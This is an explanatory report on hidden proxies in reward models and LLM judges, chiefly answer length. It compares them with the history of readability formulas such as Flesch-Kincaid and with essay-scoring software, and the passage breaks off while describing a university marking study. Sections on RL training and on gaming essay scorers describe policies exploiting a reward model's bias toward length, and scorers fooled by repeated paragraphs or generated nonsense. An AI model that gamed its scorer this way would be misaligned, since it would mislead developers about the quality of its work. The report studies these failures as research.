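# Length, sentence complexity and reading level as hidden proxies in reward models and LLM judges

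## How reward models and LLM judges score text, and what readability formulas count

Reward models and LLM judges rate text, most often text written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a number instead of a reply, and a higher number is meant to indicate a better response. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade a text or choose between two. Developers use both to train new models, pick the best of several drafts and rank models against each other, because human ratings are slow and expensive.

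Reward models and LLM judges can't measure quality directly. They rely on features of the text that tend to accompany quality, and some of these are shallow, such as the length of an answer or the number of phrases in bold. A measurable feature that stands in for what we want to measure is a proxy. We call any automated system that rates text a scorer. When a learned scorer relies on a proxy that nobody specified, the proxy is hidden. For example, longer answers may get higher scores even though nobody wrote a rule that rewards length. Readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is to read, are much older scorers that also rely on proxies, but theirs are a few counts that anyone can see in the formula.

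### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in reward models, used three datasets that get these marks in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the better answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and the label came from the instructions it was given (for instance, to be unhelpful) rather than from a comparison of the responses.

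Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. Raters often record how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which one they preferred. The resulting label is a single bit that doesn't include the rater's reasons.

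To turn such bits into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, usually written $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, while a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 4.2 means little on its own.

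The reward model itself is usually an existing language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the finished text into a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower the average of this loss over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response:

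$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below, which leads to a larger correction to the weights. The loss has no term for accuracy, clarity or length. Any feature that helps to separate chosen from rejected responses in the data will lower it, whether that feature is word count or the quality of the argument.

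### Best-of-N, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights do not change.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of batches of prompts or more. The score is the policy's only information about what the original raters wanted.

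With nothing to hold it back, the process can end in nonsense. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and followable mathematical reasoning that arrives at extremely wrong answers. Most developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$r = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same text differ. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting each response's log-probability under the frozen copy from its log-probability under the policy. A response that has become about 20 times as likely as before contributes about 3 to the divergence,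 which means a penalty of $3\lambda$.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction. It is the same for a shift towards longer answers as for an equally large shift towards more accurate ones, and answers often grow longer during training.

### LLM judges

*RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with reward models, divides reward models into discriminative ones, which output a number as described above, and generative ones, which write a judgement in words. Under this classification, an LLM judge is a generative reward model, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as the most common kind. Software extracts the grade from the judge's text. This report still uses separate names for the two, with "reward model" meaning a model trained on preferences.

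A prompt can be enough to turn an LLM into a judge. Lambert reprints a well-known example from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes a short comparison, and then picks one answer or declares a tie. The prompt lists depth and level of detail among the factors to consider, but a few lines later it includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." It is unclear how a person or a model could follow both instructions exactly, because adding detail makes an answer longer.

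A reward model learns its scoring standards from preference pairs, so changing them means retraining it. An LLM judge's standards come partly from its prompt, which anyone can quickly rewrite, and partly from its general training, which the prompt may not override. But many developers now use LLM judges to produce preference data, so a judge's bias toward long answers could pass into a reward model.

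### Surface statistics and the Flesch-Kincaid formula

A surface statistic is a property of a text that a program can count without understanding the text. The simplest is length, measured in words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Words per sentence roughly measures sentence complexity, and syllables per word roughly measures vocabulary difficulty. These measures are rough because a long sentence can be a simple list, and an easy word like "banana" can have more syllables than a harder one like "quark".

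The type-token ratio (TTR) measures variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so its TTR is 5/6, or 0.83. Writing the sentence twice lowers the ratio to 5/12, or 0.42, although the vocabulary is the same. Longer texts repeat more words, and their TTR tends to fall for that reason alone. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this by computing the ratio inside a window of fixed size, moving the window along one word at a time, and averaging the results. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, describes the method as independent of text length. An earlier index of this kind, from the 1960s, is still in use, according to *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025).

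Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use MATTR with a 50-word window to study votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They also count headings, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji. Most of these are easy to find because chat models format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that, for example, marks a bold phrase with two asterisks on either side.

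Readability formulas combine surface statistics into one number. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL), which dates from 1975 and work for the US Navy, gives a school grade in the American system. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) state it as follows in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*:

$$\mathrm{FKGL} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

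"The cat sat on the mat" is one sentence of six words, each with one syllable, so its grade level is (0.39 × 6) + (11.8 × 1) − 15.59 = −1.45. The formula can give scores too low to correspond to any school grade.

Changing "The cat sat on the mat" to "The feline reposed upon the carpet" raises the syllable count to ten and the FKGL to 6.42, nearly eight grades higher, for much the same information. Scrambling the original into "Mat the on sat cat the" leaves the score at −1.45, because word order does not affect the formula. Each extra word per sentence adds 0.39 of a grade, and each extra syllable per ten words adds 1.18.

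Tanprasert and Kauchak argue that a good metric should not be "gameable", meaning that nobody should be able to get a better score through changes that don't improve the output. We can see from FKGL's equation that it fails this condition, and how. A reward model may fail it too, but it has billions of parameters, so finding out takes experiments.

### Three relations between a feature and quality

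Longer answers may deserve higher scores. If someone asks for the side effects of a drug, an answer that lists all six is longer and better than one that stops at three. The extra length either improves the answer or comes with the improvement. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a statistical correction for length can remove some of the evidence about quality along with the bias.

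Length and quality can also share a cause. A writer who knows the subject and answers carefully will probably write more and get more right. In a collection of such answers, length predicts quality without causing it, so a careless writer who doubled the word count would not become more accurate.

A scorer can also reward length when quality does not change. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem where changing only the length of a solution may substantially alter the predicted reward. As a remedy, it proposes causal invariance, a condition under which features that do not influence true quality do not influence the score either.

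Longer answers may score higher because they are more complete, because something else makes answers both longer and better, or because the scorer rewards length itself. The first two explanations are about the texts and the third is about the scorer, so all three can be true of the same feature. For example, added length may improve an answer until it is complete, and the scorer may keep rewarding length long after that.

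A scorer can also learn to reward length because length and quality share a cause in the training data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which a hidden variable, user engagement, drives both content quality and response length, while length has no causal effect on preference. An ordinary regression of preference on length and an estimate of content quality still gives length a weight of about 0.53. Length would add nothing to a perfect measure of quality, but it can improve predictions when the measure is imperfect. With this weight, padding a response by $\Delta L$ units raises its reward by $0.53\,\Delta L$ with the content unchanged. The data are artificial, so the simulation shows that the mechanism works but not how often it operates in real reward models.

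### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Developers commonly check a reward model by counting how often it picks the response that people picked. If people preferred the longer response in 80 of 100 test pairs, a program that always picks the response with more words will match their choices 80% of the time. A scorer that assesses the content and gets 20 pairs wrong will also reach 80%. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of test, such as comparing an answer with a copy that repeats its first paragraph at the end. The word-counting program will pick the copy. Ordinary test sets contain few pairs like this, so their average scores barely reflect the difference.

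Some reward models seem to come close to counting words. The one that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT agreed with the human choice on 61.5% of pairs, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed on 55.7%. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between its scores and response length averaged 0.72. The researchers then discarded training pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. A model trained on the remaining pairs was 52.6% accurate, barely above the 50% expected by chance, though some of the fall may be due to the smaller dataset. On Stack, the same treatment took the correlation from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance, so a reward model can evidently learn something other than length when the data allow it.

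A correlation does not settle the question either, and it can mislead in both directions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), who developed the measurement method *RATE*, describe a test set in which the very negative responses also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing average rewards for positive and negative responses would then show a large effect of sentiment, even for a reward model that ignored sentiment completely. By the same logic, the 0.72 above could partly reflect longer answers that really were better. What one wants to know is the causal effect, which they write as

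$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

the average change in the reward $R$ when the response $Y$ to a prompt $X$ gains the feature and stays the same in every other respect.

Agreement with human raters has another limit as a standard, because raters take shortcuts too. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A scorer that learns the same preference for length will agree with those raters more often.

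All this matters more because scorers are also used on texts unlike those in their test sets. In best-of-N sampling, the drafts all come from one model answering one prompt. They may differ little in quality but a lot in length, and then even a modest weight on length can decide which draft wins. In reinforcement learning, the policy can start writing kinds of text that no rater ever compared. When such a run goes too far, according to Lambert, the reward typically keeps climbing while quality by any outside measure improves for a time and then declines.

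## Readability formulas tested on readers, 1940s to the present

Researchers have compared readability formulas with readers' performance since the 1920s. They have also rewritten texts to lower their difficulty scores and checked whether people understood them better. These experiments test whether the features the formulas count cause difficulty or only accompany it.

### The tests behind the formulas

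Every readability formula needs a criterion, a separate measure of difficulty that its counts have to predict. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, describe an early example from 1928. Vogel and Washburne took 700 books that 37,000 children said they liked, and used the children's reading test scores as the criterion. They then looked for features of the books that went with high scores, such as many prepositions or many words missing from a list of the 10,000 most frequent. The formula's predicted levels correlated at 0.85 with the average scores of the children who had read the books.

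By the 1940s the usual criterion for readability formulas was the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, written for schoolchildren. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) point out in *Why Readability Formulas Fail* that McCall and Crabbs intended the lessons as practice exercises, not as a measure of comprehension or text difficulty. The most respected formulas still used them. Rudolf Flesch, whose 1948 Reading Ease formula is the ancestor of FKGL, saw part of the problem. He called the grade level of children answering test questions "not the best criterion for general readability", in a passage quoted by Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. He wrote that data on how easily adults read a passage, and with how much interest, would be far better, but that no such data existed.

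According to Bruce and colleagues, designers of many later formulas checked them only against earlier formulas. This is a weak check because two formulas that both use sentence length will tend to agree even if sentence length has little to do with difficulty. George Spache, who designed a formula for children's books, admitted in 1978 that developers had seldom if ever tested whether a child at a given reading level could understand a book scored at that level.

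The study behind FKGL, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), tested 531 Navy enlisted personnel. Each took a standard reading test and then a cloze test, which involved filling in every fifth word in nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals. A passage counted as tenth-grade, for example, if half the sailors who read at tenth-grade level filled at least 35% of its gaps with exactly the right word. Regression on these 18 grade levels produced the weights in the FKGL equation.

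In Kincaid and colleagues' own table, the new formula missed the measured grade by 2.1 grades on average, and by more than one grade on 13 of the 18 passages. They write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level, which understates these errors. The formula scored a passage on rope construction at grade 11.8, but the sailors' answers put it at 16.1. It scored a passage on when to salute at 9.3, but the answers put it at 5.8, perhaps because recruits already knew when to salute. The formula was fitted to these same passages, so its errors on new texts are probably larger.

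### How well scores predict comprehension

In 1976 George Klare reviewed 65 studies that compared readability formula scores with independent measures of readers' performance. Bruce and colleagues report that 39 of the 65 found the expected relationship. Among the studies that measured comprehension instead of reading speed, only half did. Klare noted that journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so the true rate may be lower. But a simple tally counts a study that found nothing as a failure of the formula, even if the study had too few readers or texts to detect a relationship.

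Readability formulas failed most strikingly in a 1957 study by Lockman. He computed Flesch Reading Ease scores for nine sets of instructions for psychological tests and had 171 naval cadets rate how understandable they were. The two rankings correlated at −0.65, which means that the cadets tended to find the instructions with "easier" scores harder to understand. With only nine texts, however, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up about 6% of the time even if there were no relationship.

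Other studies reported that formulas explained 60 to 80% or more of the variation in difficulty. Anderson and Davison think these figures are inflated. The researchers in those studies had averaged pupils' results by grade, which removes the differences between individual readers, and had used texts ranging from very easy to very hard, where even a rough measure can explain much of the variation. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated one of the studies in 1975 with seventh-graders and texts suitable for their grade, the share explained fell from 80–85% to 20–40%. Anderson and Davison guess that the best formulas would explain about 10% of the variation for individual readers, though nobody had done the analysis.

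A formula can therefore separate a first-grade primer from a physics textbook and still be little help to a teacher choosing between two books for the same class. The grade level also depends on which formula the teacher picks. *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks* (Armbruster, Osborn and Davison, 1985) ran four popular formulas on one passage from a sixth-grade science textbook and got grades of 3.1, 4, 4.2 and 7.

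Anderson and Davison argue that counts of hard words predict difficulty mainly because hard words are a proxy for unfamiliar topics. In one experiment, American and Indian readers each read a letter about an American wedding and a letter about an Indian one. The Indian letter contained only two words that an American might not know, "sari" and "dhoti", and neither was important to the content. A test on those two words would still have predicted very well who understood the letter, because it would have separated people who knew about Indian weddings from people who did not. Teaching the Americans both words would have done little to help them understand the letter.

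Direct tests of vocabulary also found a small effect on comprehension. Freebody and Anderson replaced up to a third of the content words in school texts with harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind", and across several such experiments word difficulty explained about 4% of the variation in comprehension. Knowledge of the subject can matter far more. In one study, Navy personnel who scored high on a test of Navy technical knowledge could understand Navy texts five FKGL grades harder than low scorers could.

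### Rewriting texts to lower their scores

If long words and sentences mostly accompany difficulty rather than cause it, shortening them should do little for readers. By 1963, Klare could find only six controlled studies that had changed word or sentence difficulty, and only one had found a benefit, which came from easier words. Coleman (1962) compared two versions of a psychology textbook section, one averaging 38.6 words per sentence and the other 15.4. That difference in sentence length amounts to nine grades on FKGL, but the difference in comprehension was only marginally significant.

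The most thorough test came from the Navy. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, note that the Navy added or revised 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year and that military specifications increasingly required a particular readability score. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and made three new versions of each. In the first, they replaced words missing from lists of common words wherever they could find a suitable substitute, which changed 26% of the content words. In the second, they broke up the text until every sentence was a simple sentence with at most two phrases. The third combined both changes and lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL) by six grades.

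Navy recruits then read one version each. In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before they read the passages. Easier words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, and shorter sentences had no significant effect. Weaker readers scored slightly lower on the version with both changes than on the original.

Duffy and U'Ren then looked for conditions in which simplifying the text would help. They tested 571 recruits under severe time pressure, reasoning that people can work through difficult text if they read slowly. The weakest readers answered 30.7% of questions correctly with easier words and 26.0% without them, while shorter sentences again did not help. In a test of 124 recruits that used a cloze test instead of questions, scores on the original and fully simplified versions differed by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant.

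Only the fourth experiment found an effect large enough to matter. Its 244 recruits had to answer from memory, seeing the questions only after they had finished reading. Easier words raised the weaker readers' performance by 13 percent. Even in this experiment FKGL predicted the benefit poorly, because easier words lowered it the least of the three revisions and helped the most. Adding shorter sentences lowered FKGL much further but produced worse results than easier words alone.

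The test questions may have been too crude to detect differences in difficulty, which could explain these results. To check, Duffy and U'Ren went back to the experiments with 230 and 244 recruits and compared the eight passages within each version. The last two columns below give the correlation between a passage's FKGL and the number of correct answers. This correlation should be negative if the formula works.

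| Version | Words per sentence | Average FKGL | Correlation, questions seen first | Correlation, answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Shorter sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

Recruits did better on passages with lower FKGL scores in every version except the one with easier words. Eight passages are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the correlations suggest that the questions were sensitive to real differences in difficulty. So FKGL was a fair guide to which of the original passages were hard, but lowering a passage's FKGL by six grades barely helped. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that this is because conscientious writers, who tend to use simple words and short sentences, also organise their material well and give examples. Shortening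 the sentences changes one sign of good writing without improving the organisation or adding examples.

Revisions can also help readers without lowering the readability score. Charrow and Charrow (1979) rewrote the instructions that judges read to juries in two ways. As Anderson and Davison describe the study, one set of revisions simplified words and shortened sentences to lower the score. People remembered these no better than the originals, and in some cases worse. For the other set, the Charrows identified the important points, cut distracting phrases and matched each sentence's structure to its content. People recalled and paraphrased these versions significantly better, although the readability scores had hardly changed.

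For example, one original sentence requires that the injured person's negligence "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". In the revision, the plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury, through his own negligence". Both full sentences have 17 words and, by our count, 32 syllables, so both have an FKGL of 13.25.

Beck and colleagues (1984) revised two stories from school readers by fixing pronouns with unclear antecedents, explaining unfamiliar concepts and spelling out how the parts of each story were related. The revised stories scored a full grade harder on readability, but both stronger and weaker third-graders remembered more of the central events.

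### The tree-and-bark sentence

School publishers had been editing texts to fit readability formulas. In many American states, they could sell a series of school readers only if it met readability criteria. Davison and colleagues (1980) studied texts that one publisher had adapted in this way and, according to Bruce and colleagues, concluded that the changes often made the texts harder.

The best-known example is about trees after a forest fire. The original sentence is "If given a chance before another fire comes ..." The adapted version splits this after "wounds" and makes the second sentence "It will grow new bark over the burned part."

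The original has 23 words and 29 syllables in one sentence. The adapted version has 24 words and 29 syllables in two. Their grade levels are

$$0.39 \times 23 + 11.8 \times \frac{29}{23} - 15.59 = 8.26$$

and

$$0.39 \times \frac{24}{2} + 11.8 \times \frac{29}{24} - 15.59 = 3.35.$$

Adding one full stop and changing a few words lowers the text from an eighth-grade reading level to a third-grade one. Shorter sentences account for 4.3 of the 4.9 grades, and the rest comes from fewer syllables per word, because the changes add a word but no syllables.

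The edit removed the word "by", which told the reader that growing bark is how the tree heals. In the new version, healing and growing bark could be two separate things, and the reader has to infer the connection. An adult will do this without noticing, but the publisher simplified the text for children, and a child who doesn't know what bark is for may miss the connection.

Bruce and colleagues say only that the new version may be harder, and they report no test of this pair, but experiments on similar sentences support them. Anderson and Davison give the example "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Moving the switch may have turned the lights off, or the lights may have failed and the speaker moved the switch to get them back. Adding "because" makes clear which event caused the other, but it also makes the text longer. Irwin and Pulver (1984) found that fifth- and eighth-graders understood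 such reversible pairs better with an explicit conjunction, and that weaker readers benefited as much as stronger ones.

Writing to satisfy a readability formula can remove the logic from whole paragraphs. Armbruster and colleagues imagine a textbook author who has to explain why the pores of a leaf close at night. The version that satisfies the formula lists the events without connecting them: the light fades, photosynthesis slows, carbon dioxide builds up, the guard cells relax, the pores close. The author then writes a fuller version with "because", "thus" and "consequently", but has to discard it. We calculate an FKGL of about 5.5 for the list and 8.1 for the explanation.

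### Six conditions, and what "honestly written" means

From failures like these, Bruce and colleagues drew up a list of conditions under which a readability formula could be valid:

- Readers can take as much time as they like, which rules out television captions.
- The text is "honestly written", meaning that nobody wrote it to satisfy a readability formula.
- Higher-level features such as organisation and the writer's intentions don't need separate attention.
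- The reader's purpose makes no difference, so that skimming, studying and reading for pleasure are equivalent.
- Averages over many texts and readers are informative about one text and one reader.
- The readers are like the people on whom the formula was validated.

They could think of no use of formulas that met all six conditions and improved on an intuitive estimate. Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL), for instance, usually fails the last condition because it was validated in 1974 on Navy personnel reading Navy manuals.

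The condition about honest writing differs from the others because it concerns how the text was written. If a teacher explains burned trees to eight-year-olds in short sentences and the text gets a grade level of 3.35, the score is decent evidence that the text is easy, since people who write short sentences for children usually also choose familiar ideas and put them in a sensible order. An editor could get the same score for an eighth-grade text by splitting its sentences, but the text would keep its eighth-grade ideas and lose some of the connections between them. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of easy reading once writers know the target.

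Kincaid and colleagues recognized that including sentence length makes a formula easier to game. In the report that introduced FKGL, they remark that it is then "fairly simple to simply cut sentences in two". They mention that formulas based only on word difficulty have the advantage of being harder to satisfy mechanically, but they kept sentence length because it improved predictions. In a closely related formula that they refitted on the same data, adding sentence length raised the share of variation explained from 41.6% to 57.6%.

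### The case for the formulas

Anderson and Davison, who are critics of the formulas, acknowledge that Klare and Jeanne Chall, another leading readability researcher, wrote clearly about what formulas leave out, and that both had reported by 1963 that simplifying words and sentences does not consistently improve comprehension. Klare and Chall also thought the evidence overall showed that vocabulary and sentence complexity account for a large part of how well people understand texts. They saw a formula as a rough prediction about a finished text, and publishers who used formulas as instructions for writing did so against their advice.

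Readability formulas predict comprehension reasonably well. According to a review that Kincaid and colleagues cite, existing formulas correlated at about 0.70 with schoolchildren's performance on comprehension tests. Correlations were similar for the Navy passages in their original form.

Klare also responded to the failed rewriting experiments by arguing that easier text makes no difference to people who are highly motivated, already know the subject or have plenty of time. He added that an experiment must change both words and sentences by a large amount to show an effect. This is a fair criticism of many small studies, but it applies less well to Duffy and U'Ren, who designed their experiments to address it, with unfamiliar topics, unmotivated recruits, a test under time pressure and a six-grade change in reading level.

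Klare also distinguished writing to the formula, in which the writer looks for a short word, from readable writing, in which the writer looks for a good word that will probably also be short. Duffy and U'Ren meant to test readable writing and concluded that it rarely helps. But their rules were strict, with fixed word lists and a ban on all but simple sentences, and a defender of readable writing could reasonably reply that no good writer works like that. The successful revisions of jury instructions and children's stories suggest that skilled editing does help, but that the score doesn't indicate whether the editing was skilled.

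The strongest argument for formulas may be that the alternatives cost more. Nobody can test 400,000 pages a year on sailors. Expert judges are cheaper, but Duffy and U'Ren report that the judges disagree about which texts are easier to understand. Officials who want to require clear writing in insurance policies need a standard that both sides can check, and about two thirds of the American states with such requirements had chosen a formula. Duffy and U'Ren proposed an elaborate standard that covered graphics and layout, and a specialist on each production team with sole responsibility for making the text usable. They doubted that the standard would be cost-effective by itself. Anderson and Davison also concede that no clear or widely accepted alternative existed in 1986.

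They reply that the warnings are not part of the formula. A score of 8.3 looks the same whether or not the user has read Klare's advice on interpreting it, and a busy editor who must meet a required grade level has a strong reason to split the sentence.

### Formulas against human judgments since 2025

Researchers now have much more data from readers, and they can also use LLM judges as an alternative to formulas. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight formulas on 60 summaries of scientific papers for the general public, which people had rated for reading ease from 1 to 5. FKGL, still the most popular readability measure in that field, had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings. Dale-Chall, which counts unfamiliar words instead of syllables, had the highest correlation, 0.37, and one formula's correlation was slightly negative.

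For example, readers gave a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary explains the term as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers, but the long words in the name still raise the grade level. With only 60 summaries, all these correlations are uncertain. The true correlation for FKGL could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.4.

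Cachola and colleagues prompted five language models to act as judges, and all five did better than every formula, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. The prompt told the models not to use Flesch-Kincaid or other formulas.

The formulas did less badly in a larger comparison. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) used five collections of English texts with difficulty labels. They measured agreement with the labels using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower figures than the ordinary kind. The Flesch grade-level formula ranged from 0.15 on science summaries to 0.58 on explanations that people had chosen for different levels of education. An LLM judge given no examples ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Part of the variation may come from the labels, since some record readers' opinions and others record the text's intended school grade.

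On four of the five collections, some simple count did at least as well as the well-known formulas. For explanations written by GPT-4, word count correlated at 0.46 with the educational level readers assigned, and no formula exceeded 0.39. For explanations from human sources, word count correlated at only 0.15. Belem and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4 writing more when it aims at a higher level. A count that works well on one model's output may therefore be nearly useless on other text.

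Formulas do worst when the texts are simplified versions of single sentences. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, compared eight formulas and 1,066 other text statistics with crowdworkers' ratings of 600 such sentences. No measure correlated with the simplicity ratings much above 0.2, and none of the formulas was among the ten best. This test is hard for the formulas because they were designed for whole passages, and a single sentence contains very little for them to count.

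Ratings record people's opinions of a text, which is still not what Flesch wanted. Gruteke Klein and colleagues came closer by tracking the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native speakers of English, as they read newspaper paragraphs. Each paragraph had an original version and a simpler one, which experienced language teachers wrote using their own judgment rather than a formula. Native speakers spent an average of 12 milliseconds less per word on the simpler versions, and the others spent 32 milliseconds less.

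The researchers then tested whether the paragraphs whose scores had improved most had also become the easiest to read. For most formulas the relationship was weak, and often it was not statistically significant. Surprisal, which measures how unlikely each word is, according to a language model, given the words before it, was a much better predictor. Most formulas looked better when the researchers ignored the pairing and compared different texts. This suggests that the formulas' scores reflect a text's topic as well as its style, much as Anderson and Davison had argued.

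LLM judges did well with ratings but poorly on this test. Gruteke Klein and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the grade level of each text, and changes in their answers also predicted changes in reading ease poorly. One possible reason is that the models have learned how people talk about difficulty. Belem and colleagues found that the reason raters gave most often for their labels was the wording, such as the presence of scientific terms. A judge that reacts to the same words will agree with the raters, whether or not those words slow readers down.

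## Marks and votes compared with text statistics

Many essays, summaries and chatbot answers already have scores from people, software or both. Researchers can compute surface statistics for these texts and use regression to find which ones predict the scores. This method takes little effort and uses the kinds of text that scorers rate in practice, but a statistic can predict a score without influencing it.

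### Essay-scoring software and its critics

According to Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, automated essay scoring began in 1966 with a program called Project Essay Grade. Its designer, Ellis Page, called the intrinsic qualities of writing "trins" and measurable approximations to them "proxes". *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English in the United States, reports that some later programs estimate the sophistication of a writer's vocabulary from average word length, and the development of ideas from the number and length of sentences in each paragraph.

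Advocates of essay-scoring programs pointed out that the programs' scores closely matched those of human graders. In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that much of this agreement came from essay length. In the standard collection of test essays, people also gave longer essays higher marks, so a program could do well by relying on length. Perelman also criticised a much-publicised 2012 study by Shermis and Hamner, which claimed that software scored essays as accurately as human readers. His main objection in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) is that they never defined the writing ability they were measuring. Half of their samples were single paragraphs rather than essays.

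For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing specialists, linguists and computer experts to fool e-rater, the essay scorer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). According to NCTE's summary, human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of these essays, while e-rater came within one point of the readers on 65%. E-rater overrated essays more often than it underrated them. It gave the top score of 6 to some essays that people scored very low. Some of these repeated whole paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with it instead of analysing it. E-rater also underrated essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

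Because the writers were trying to cause errors, the 65% doesn't estimate e-rater's ordinary accuracy. But it does show how little could be learned about e-rater from agreement on ordinary essays, which seldom repeat whole paragraphs. ETS later changed e-rater to flag such repetition and send the essay to a human rater, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), which briefly summarizes the original study under the same title.

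Other ways of exploiting the proxies remained. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that writes incoherent prose containing suitable proxies, and several essay scorers give this prose high scores. ETS researchers responded in 2018 with another check, which can identify the program's essays. Each check catches a known trick, but the scores of all other essays still depend on the proxies.

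The human marks in these comparisons also have problems. NCTE argues that human graders agree with software partly because testing programmes train them to grade like it, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate. ETS acknowledges that researchers know little about how raters think while marking.

### University assignments marked by staff and by three LLMs

Researchers have to infer an LLM judge's proxies from its scores, because there is no list of them to inspect. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, did this with 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. The Cambridge texts were exam essays, and the others were coursework such as essays, research reports and case studies. Academic staff had already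 marked all of them for the students' degrees, on the usual British scale of 0 to 100.

In March 2026 GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same assignments without seeing any marked examples. Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments to choose the most accurate of 27 prompts for each model, and report their main results on the other 608. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to models that had been more accurate at each university.

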